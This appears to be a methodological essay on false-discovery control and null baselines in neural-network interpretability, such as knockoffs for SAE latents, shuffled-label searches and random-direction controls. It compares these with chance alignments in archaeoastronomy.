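Suppose that ten features have W values of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and that q is 20%.

| Threshold t | Wins by at least t | Losses by at least t | (1 + losses) / wins |
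|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 2 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 38% |

The smallest threshold that passes is 0.6, so the rule selects six features. At a target of 10%, it would select none, because it needs at least ten wins even with no losses.

The extra 1 in the formula guards against false reports when the list is short. If all ten features were null, the W largest in absolute value would be positive half the time. Without the extra 1, the estimated false share at that threshold would be 0/1, so at least half of such searches would report an accident. With it, the rule would report features only if the five largest values were all positive, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

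### 129 latents from film reviews

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and an existing SAE with 32,768 latents for one of its layers. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, so that there would be many more sentences than latents. The selection ignored the labels, so it did not favour latents that happened to match them. Enkhbayar then compared the 512 latents with their 512 copies using a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The target rate was 10%.

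The rule selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. If L latents lost to their copies by at least that margin, then

(1 + L) / 129 ≤ 0.10,

so L is at most 11. In fact it must be exactly 11, unless some values tie. The rule takes the lowest threshold that passes, so the next margin down must belong to a loss that pushes the ratio above 10%, which requires 11 losses already.

The estimated false share is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%. Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, not any single list. Even with perfect copies, which make accidental wins and losses equally likely, a search with 11 accidental losses could easily have about 4 to 23 accidental wins, or 3% to 18% of the list.

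The list also depends on which random copies are drawn, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed. *Network knockoffs* (2026) warns that different draws can produce different selections. Repeating the search with, say, 20 seeds would show which of the 129 latents are selected nearly every time.

### The left half of the histogram

In a histogram of W, losses fall to the left of zero and wins to the right. Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, reflect the left half across zero and use it as an estimate of the accidental wins. The Prestons' background estimate follows the same logic and has the same main bias. Both estimates are too high if something real is counted as background, which here would be a genuine sentiment latent that loses to its copy.

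Both methods use the background measured in one place to estimate the background in another. The sun-dagger survey has to assume that the background is flat, which depends on the rock and shadows. In the sentiment search, the symmetry of W follows from how the researcher built the copies, and has to be assumed only if the copies are faulty.

Flipping the histogram also shows where the accidents are. Xiang and colleagues split lists of HIV mutations linked to drug resistance into thirds by the size of W and checked them against an independent dataset. A much larger share of the mutations were false in the third nearest the threshold than in the third with the largest W. The pattern seems similar in Enkhbayar's search, where the largest loss was 0.445 and six of the 11 losses were between 0.158 and 0.297, while the ten best latents all won by more than 0.8. A researcher following up the list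 should expect most of the accidents near the bottom.

### Copies that are almost never zero

Nobody knows the joint distribution of 512 latents, so Enkhbayar treated it as a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, a Gaussian copy x̃ satisfies

cov(xⱼ, x̃ₖ) = Σⱼₖ for j ≠ k, and cov(xⱼ, x̃ⱼ) = Σⱼⱼ − s,

where s sets how far each copy differs from its original. The means and covariances then survive any swap. The whole joint distribution survives only if the latents really are Gaussian.

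The latents are far from Gaussian. Among the ten with the highest W, the share of inputs on which a latent is active ranges from 5% to 74%. The least active one is exactly zero on about 95% of inputs, while its copy contains Gaussian noise and is almost never exactly zero, so anyone comparing the two columns could tell which is the copy. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract, but the paper also claims a guarantee that makes "no assumptions about feature independence or normality".

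This could make null latents win too often. Suppose a logistic regression can't fully capture how sentiment depends on the praise latent, and the exclamation-mark latent is zero in mostly the same sentences. The regression may then use the exclamation-mark latent to improve its fit, even though that latent is null. Its copy would help less because it reproduces the correlation but not the shared zeros. If null latents won 60% of the contests decided by at least 0.158, the 11 losses would imply about 16 accidental wins, or 13% of the list. If they won 75%, there would be 33 accidental wins, or 26%.

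Gaussian copies can work even when the features are not Gaussian. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, applied them to HIV mutation data, which are categorical, and the false discovery rate stayed near its 20% target in almost all cases. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the rate stays on target as the sample grows, provided that W depends only on means and covariances, as it does with simple correlations or linear regression weights. They do not cover penalised logistic regression, and they conjecture that statistics which use more of the distribution need copies that match more of it. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, show that the false discovery rate can exceed its target by more as the error in the assumed distribution grows. They also say that matching only means and covariances can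 fail when features have heavy tails (fairly common extreme values), which is a worry for a latent that is usually zero and occasionally large.

Newer methods offer two ways around the problem. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) makes copies with a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, and then replaces each copy's values with the original's values of the same rank. A latent that is zero in 95% of sentences would get a copy that is also zero in 95%, but those zeros may not fall in the right sentences relative to other latents. The paper's simulations used only 50 features.

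*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) makes two fakes of each feature and compares them with each other instead of with the original. Each fake is a prediction of the feature plus a randomly chosen prediction error. The first prediction uses only the other features, and the second also uses the label. If the feature is null, the label doesn't improve the prediction, so the two fakes have the same distribution and a trained model should do equally well with either. Neither fake has to look like a real latent, so the missing zeros would no longer bias the comparison. The proof of false discovery control assumes that the two ideal predictions are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them.

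A simpler precaution is to test the copies before using them. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes ways to check whether swapping features with their copies changes the distribution of the data, including one that compares each observation with its nearest neighbours. Gaussian copies of sparse latents would probably fail this check.

### The other 383 latents

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the rule limits false selections, not how many informative latents it misses. An informative latent can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because its copy is too similar to it. Enkhbayar used the same s for every latent, and Candès and colleagues warn that this leaves copies nearly indistinguishable from their originals when there are many features. If a copy has a correlation of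 0.96 with its original, the regression can hardly distinguish between them when assigning weight.

The unselected latents don't look like a group of nulls either. The published averages imply that, without the 11 large losses, their wins add up to about 15 and their losses to about 7.5. If the signs were random, the gap would typically be about a fifth as large. So either many unselected latents carry some information about sentiment, which would undermine the 75% figure, or null latents beat their imperfect copies too often, which would undermine the 10% guarantee.

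Enkhbayar also interprets latents with strongly negative W as "actively misleading". But null latents should lose to their synthetic copies about half the time, sometimes by a lot, and the method relies on those losses. A loss of 0.445 in a group of 512 needs no special explanation.

The separation between selected and unselected latents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's d of 1.79, meaning the two groups' average W values differ by 1.79 standard deviations. But sorting any set of numbers and cutting it in two will separate the averages. With pure bell-curve noise, Cohen's d between the top quarter and the rest is about 2.7.

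### What a selected latent does

If the method works as intended, a selected latent is associated with the label even after accounting for the other 511. The analysis excluded the remaining 32,256 latents, so a latent could be selected because it correlates with a better sentiment latent that was not active enough to pass the initial filter.

As with a probe, a latent's success on the test doesn't show that the model uses it, because the test doesn't measure Pythia's output. A latent for "awful" could easily pass even if nothing later in the network depended on it. Enkhbayar accepts that the method shows only association and suggests combining it with interventions.

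Enkhbayar also cites a classifier's accuracy of 77.4% as evidence that the latents encode sentiment, but measured it on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The paper attributes the figure to the 129 selected latents in one place and to all 512 latents plus their copies in another. The difference is large, because an unpenalised linear classifier fitted to 4,096 sentences with evenly split labels would get about 57% of them right using 129 columns of pure noise, and about 72% using 1,024. The penalty in Enkhbayar's classifier would lower both figures somewhat, while using the same labels to select the 129 columns would raise the first. Accuracy on sentences not used for selection or fitting would be much better evidence.

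## What a random-placement count can bound in a search for a concept

Knockoffs are meant to limit the share of findings that are false, while the search at Picture Rocks produced a number of light wedges per hill. Neither figure can substitute for the other. The conclusions a count of chance matches can support depend on what the researcher placed at random and what stayed fixed.

| Case | Placed at random | Held fixed | Result |
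|---|---|---|---|
| Noon crossings on Fajada Butte | Nothing; the calculation assumes random crossing times | The twenty carvings | A chance match rate |
| The Prestons' survey | Nothing; other dates supply the background | The carvings and the rock | A false share of about 18% |
| Picture Rocks | Nothing; the observers looked for wedges on bare rock | The hill and the date | One to five opportunities for a match per hill |
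| Probes on random networks | The network's weights | The architecture, the text and the probing method | A p-value for the trained network's score |
| Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder | The directions that activate the latents | The network and the text | Average scores, and a chance match rate of 30% at one threshold |
| Rotated image classifier | The axes of one layer | The images, labels and criterion | A drop of 80% in the number of matched concepts |
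| Enkhbayar's knockoffs | A synthetic copy of each latent | The sentences and their labels | A target of 10% for the false discovery rate |

Interpretability researchers usually compare their false alarms with those in brain imaging, genetics or psychology. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with sun daggers, so no specialist in interpretability or sun daggers has reviewed the one made here.

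None of the three sun-dagger studies used random placement, but other archaeoastronomers have applied it to buildings and standing stones, which are easy to move on paper. Towers (2016), in *Astronomical Alignments of the Sun Temple site in Mesa Verde National Park*, studied a Pueblo ceremonial complex in Colorado whose four round, tower-like structures give 22 possible lines of sight. Towers compared these lines with the rising and setting points of 28 sacred bodies, counting the Sun, Moon and Venus several times for their different extremes. For 86% of the bodies, the declination was within 1° of a line's, which counted as a match. Towers then rotated the whole plan by a random angle 10,000 times, which preserved the dependence between the lines. The combined p-value for the matched bodies and lines was 0.0023.

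Even with a p-value that small, a substantial share of the matches could be accidental. Towers also tested stars with no known sacred role, and 58% of them matched. At that rate, chance alone would match about 16 of the 28 sacred bodies, compared with the 24 that did match. If the builders always hit the bodies they aimed at, all four misses came from bodies they didn't aim at. Those bodies should miss 42% of the time, so there are probably nine or ten of them, of which five or six match by accident. That is about 23% of the 24 matches, but because the estimate rests on only four misses, the true figure could easily be twice as high.

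*Wurdi Youang* (2012) applies a similar method to an Aboriginal stone arrangement in Australia. The simulation placed the viewing points and outlying stones at random near their real positions 10,000 times. Only 25 of the simulated arrangements, or 0.25%, scored higher than the real one for pointing at the solstice and equinox sunsets. That rate applies to a single arrangement chosen in advance. If archaeoastronomers checked 400 arrangements, they should expect one to score that well by chance.

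### 32,768 latents and one concept

The following search is invented, but its dictionary is the same size as the one in Enkhbayar's sentiment search. A researcher wants to find latents that respond to legal language. To pass, a latent must reach a minimum score on a set of labelled passages. Null placements reach that score once in a thousand times, so the expected number of accidents is

32,768 × 0.001 ≈ 33.

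If 80 latents pass, the estimated false share is 33/80, or 41%. About 47 latents should be genuine, though the count doesn't identify them.

The 41% is only as accurate as the estimate of p. If the one-in-a-thousand estimate came from 10 matches among 10,000 independent null placements, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The expected number of accidents could then be between 16 and 60, and the false share between 20% and 75%.

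Correlation between latents leaves the expected 33 accidental matches unchanged but makes the actual number much less predictable. If the latents were independent, chance would nearly always produce between 22 and 44 matches, so 80 would be overwhelming evidence that some are real. If the latents instead came in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, chance would produce 3.3 matching groups on average, and eight or more groups, or at least 80 latents, about 2% of the time. The same 80 matches would then be only fairly good evidence.

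### Comparing the best with the best

The researcher can account for these correlations without modeling them by shuffling the labels, scoring all 32,768 latents against the shuffled labels, and recording the best score. The researcher repeats this 100 times and compares the best score from the real labels with the 100 best scores from shuffled labels. As in the comparison with random networks, these 101 scores should rank in random order if no latent has any connection with the labels. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between latents, so they don't bias the comparison.

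*When Features Beat Noise* (2025) applies the same ranking argument to one candidate at a time. A feature with no link to the outcome beats the best of 19 noise features one time in 20. If none of the 32,768 latents in a search were linked to the outcome, over 1,600 would still be expected to pass this test, so the fair comparison is between whole searches of the same size.

The null winners also provide a threshold for the other latents. Any latent that scores above the fifth-highest of the 100 null winners passes at the 5% level. Suppose 12 of the 80 latents clear this threshold. The researcher can be fairly confident that none of the 12 is an accident, but the list leaves out about 35 latents that are probably genuine.

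*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) searches for relationships between earlier and later weather, then disconnects the two in 100 "permutation universes" and repeats the whole search in each. The repetition includes tuning thresholds and checking that a relationship reproduces across winters. The study estimates uncertainty by resampling whole universes, which is appropriate because candidates within a universe are not independent. But if none of the 100 universes had produced a discovery, no resample would contain one either, and the interval would run from zero to zero even though the true rate could be as high as about 3 universes in 100.

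Each random trial must repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction in a language model's activation space that supposedly orders 75 social roles in five levels, from micro to macro. The direction comes from a contrast between labelled roles. The evidence for the order was strong when the study kept the direction and shuffled only the labels, but weaker when it also rebuilt the direction from each set of shuffled labels. A direction built to separate two groups of roles will usually separate them to some extent even if the groups are random.

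### The cost of a strict bound

Suppose n independent null placements produce no matches. If the chance match rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

| Expected accidents allowed among 32,768 latents | Highest allowed p | Null placements needed, with no matches |
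|---:|---:|---:|
| 33 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 98,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000015 | 2 million |

Two million random placements would be infeasible on a hillside, but 60 shuffled searches of a network supply nearly that many, at 32,768 per search. These placements aren't independent, because latents in the same search share passages and labels, so the researcher can count searches instead. If none of the 60 shuffled searches returns a match, the chance that such a search returns any match is below 3/60, or 5%, however correlated the latents are.

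Sixty null searches is three times the 20 needed for a significance test, which establishes less. A real search that beats all 20 is unusual compared with them, but that alone doesn't show that the chance of an accidental match is below 5%.

### What the bound requires

The researcher has to fix the criterion and the search space before seeing the results, then count every concept, layer and dataset tried. Looking for ten concepts in five layers using four datasets makes 200 searches. If each has a 5% chance of returning an accidental match, we would expect about ten such matches. A paper that described only the best of the 200 results and gave its error rate as 5% would greatly understate the chance that the search would produce such a result by accident.

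Analytic choices multiply in the same way. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured their effect on circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal connections that supposedly explain one behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2, a small language model, works out which of two people receives something. Combining published options for seven analytic choices gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit by which layers contributed most and how many components took part. Two analyses led to different summaries 73% of the time. Early layers contributed most in the most common summary and late layers in the next most common, so an analyst could have reported either summary after trying a few reasonable settings.

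The bound also requires null placements that resemble the real candidates in every way that affects matching. Mahale's comparison with random circuits shows that this can be hard. The random circuits had the same range of sizes as the discovered ones, but their statements differed in only 68% of pairs, so they looked more stable than the discovered circuits.

Circuit size caused this odd result. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components that Mahale tracked, so it always gets the same statement. Circuits that large make up 45% of the collection, and because they always agree, they lower the rate of different statements among random circuits. Only about a fifth of all pairs contain two circuits of the same size. When Mahale compared circuits only within each size, the order reversed, and discovered circuits got different statements in 27% of pairs while random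 ones did in 42%.

The average over sizes still hides a split:

| Connections in the circuit | Discovered circuits: pairs that differ | Random circuits: pairs that differ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 connections, but less stable from 500 to 2,000. The larger random circuits agree with one another because they each include a bit of everything. Only one statement can be assigned to them, so they are useless as a null for judging stability.

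Random directions often have the opposite weakness of being too easy to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested concept directions by removing them from a model's activations, which reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66% on average. Removing a concept direction typically had about 2,550 times the effect of removing a random one. But a random direction barely overlaps with any fixed one in a high-dimensional space, so removing it hardly changes anything. Almost any direction along which the activations vary strongly would probably have had a much larger effect than a random one too. The study used ten random directions per concept, which can't give a p-value below 1/11. Using two million random directions would give a tiny p-value without making the comparison more informative.

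Even a weak null like this can be a stricter baseline than guessing. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions detected concepts far more accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, averaged over 11 tasks. The directions learned by two standard fine-tuning methods did only slightly better than the random ones, though they would have looked impressive compared with guessing.

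*SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of null for directions that steer a model's output. The loosest kind is random in the whole activation space and preserves only the direction's length. A stricter kind is random within the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The strictest uses the same data as the real direction, which is the average of the differences dᵢ between paired examples with and without the concept. The null gives each difference a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, before averaging:

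v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ.

This preserves the data and the method but breaks the consistent link with the concept, though it can leave traces of the concept behind. If every difference pointed exactly the same way, each null direction would be either the real direction or its opposite. The more consistent the real effect, the more the null will resemble it.

A null can resemble the candidates so closely that no candidate could beat it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, then measured how strongly they aligned with a set of directions for moral concepts. In a Qwen model, a direction would have needed an alignment of 0.92 out of 1 to beat 95% of the random ones, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. A few dimensions of Qwen's activations take very large values and dominate the covariance,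 so nearly all the random directions point along them. The study's main remedy is to rescale every dimension by its own standard deviation first.

Lin and colleagues drew the random neurons for their steering tests from all layers of the model. If the neurons they selected for a concept are concentrated in a few influential layers, some of those neurons' advantage over the random ones may come from the layers they are in. Random sets with as many neurons in each layer as the selected set would remove that possibility.

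### Matches that repeat and still mislead

An accidental sun dagger recurs every year. Seeing it on ten solstices confirms that the light falls there, but adds no evidence beyond the first sighting that anyone intended it. Similarly, a match found in a network can recur reliably and still be accidental.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron that seemed to have three meanings. They fed BERT sentences from several sources and read the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described somebody taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher with only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern, and more text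 from the same source would probably have confirmed it.

The team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

With random sentences as the null, chance explains at most 14/80, or 18%, of the patterns for neurons, but neurons have no advantage when the null is random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the BERT study gave no confidence intervals. With only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the study could have missed a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points. Neither comparison would have revealed the changing meanings, which Bolukbasi and colleagues found by trying four collections of text. The average neuron showed 2.5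 different patterns across the four.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a shared topic, and that topic depends on the collection. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 30 patterns in 52 directions, and another reported 40 in 25 (a direction could have more than one pattern).

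Their word counts show how little an accident rate can reveal about this kind of error. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Two of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. In the novels, 27% of neuron–word pairs had one, so chance explains only about 6% (1.7/27) of these trends. But only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, so about 93% of the pairs with a trend in the novels lacked one in at least one other collection. Some may have lacked one only because a single small reversal breaks a trend, but most of the trends in the novels were real there and did not hold for English text in general.

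A latent can also track a correlate of the concept. In the invented search, suppose that all the legal passages come from court judgments with numbered paragraphs. A latent that responds to numbered paragraphs would pass easily, and it would pass again on new judgments. No shuffled search would match its score, because the association isn't luck, but the label "legal language" would still be wrong.

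Beating chance also doesn't show which of several explanations is right. In Mahale's study, two discovered circuits shared on average 14% of their combined connections, about 45 times what random circuits of typical size would share, so the discovery methods were clearly picking up something about the network. But half of all pairs shared 4% or less, and the sets of examples the circuits got right overlapped hardly more than their overall accuracy would produce.

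A preference for simple explanations may not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a small network in which two units each copy the input. An explanation that uses only the first unit is exactly as simple as one that uses only the second. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the units equally can favor one explanation over the other.

### What held-out data and interventions add

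Held-out data are good at exposing matches that arose by accident in a limited sample. If the 33 accidental latents passed because of quirks in the original passages, each has only a one in a thousand chance of passing again on fresh ones, so probably none will. But the latent for numbered paragraphs will pass again if the fresh passages are also court judgments. The new data have to differ in whatever might have produced the match. The researcher could use contracts without numbered paragraphs and recipes with numbered steps. A latent for legal language should respond to the contracts, and a latent for numbering to the recipes.

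Neuron 221 would have failed this kind of test on a second dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets to support any claim about what a neuron means. Requiring the same match in every dataset also makes chance matches much rarer. If the four datasets were independent, chance would produce steady word trends in all of them for only about one pair in 13 million, so the 1.9% that survived are almost certainly real.

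Interventions provide a different kind of evidence from counts. The chipped notch at Picture Rocks is valuable because it may record something a person did to the rock, which a count of light wedges can't show. Similarly, a researcher can raise a latent's activation and read what the model writes. If the model starts to number its paragraphs whatever the subject, the latent probably tracks the numbering. If the model writes about plaintiffs and statutes in unnumbered prose, "legal language" becomes a much better label. Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that fit equally well, for example by setting two redundant units one at a time.

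These results also need to be compared with random placements, because a model's output can change for many reasons. In one case, intervening on random neurons made a model more likely to call silence "happy".

### Does exploration need an error rate?

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and the people doing it could object that a search for ideas needs no error rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable, since Anna Sofaer could not have written a match criterion for the spiral on Fajada Butte before she noticed the light. Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to begin with intuition, provided they turn it into a hypothesis that a later test could refute.

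That later test needs an error rate, but it covers far fewer candidates. If the researcher tests the 80 latents on new passages with the same criterion, chance should produce at most 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 matches on average, instead of 33. The passages have to be new because the researcher chose these latents for their high scores on the old ones. The exemption also ends when somebody publishes the labels as findings, because readers can't tell from a label like "legal language" whether anyone has tested the latent or only looked at its top ten passages.

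A rough count is useful even during exploration, because follow-up experiments take time. If 80 latents pass the criterion and about 33 are expected to pass by accident, about two in five follow-ups would be wasted. If only 35 had passed, nearly all would probably be accidents, and the researcher would do better to change the criterion than to investigate each one. Twenty shuffled searches would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.
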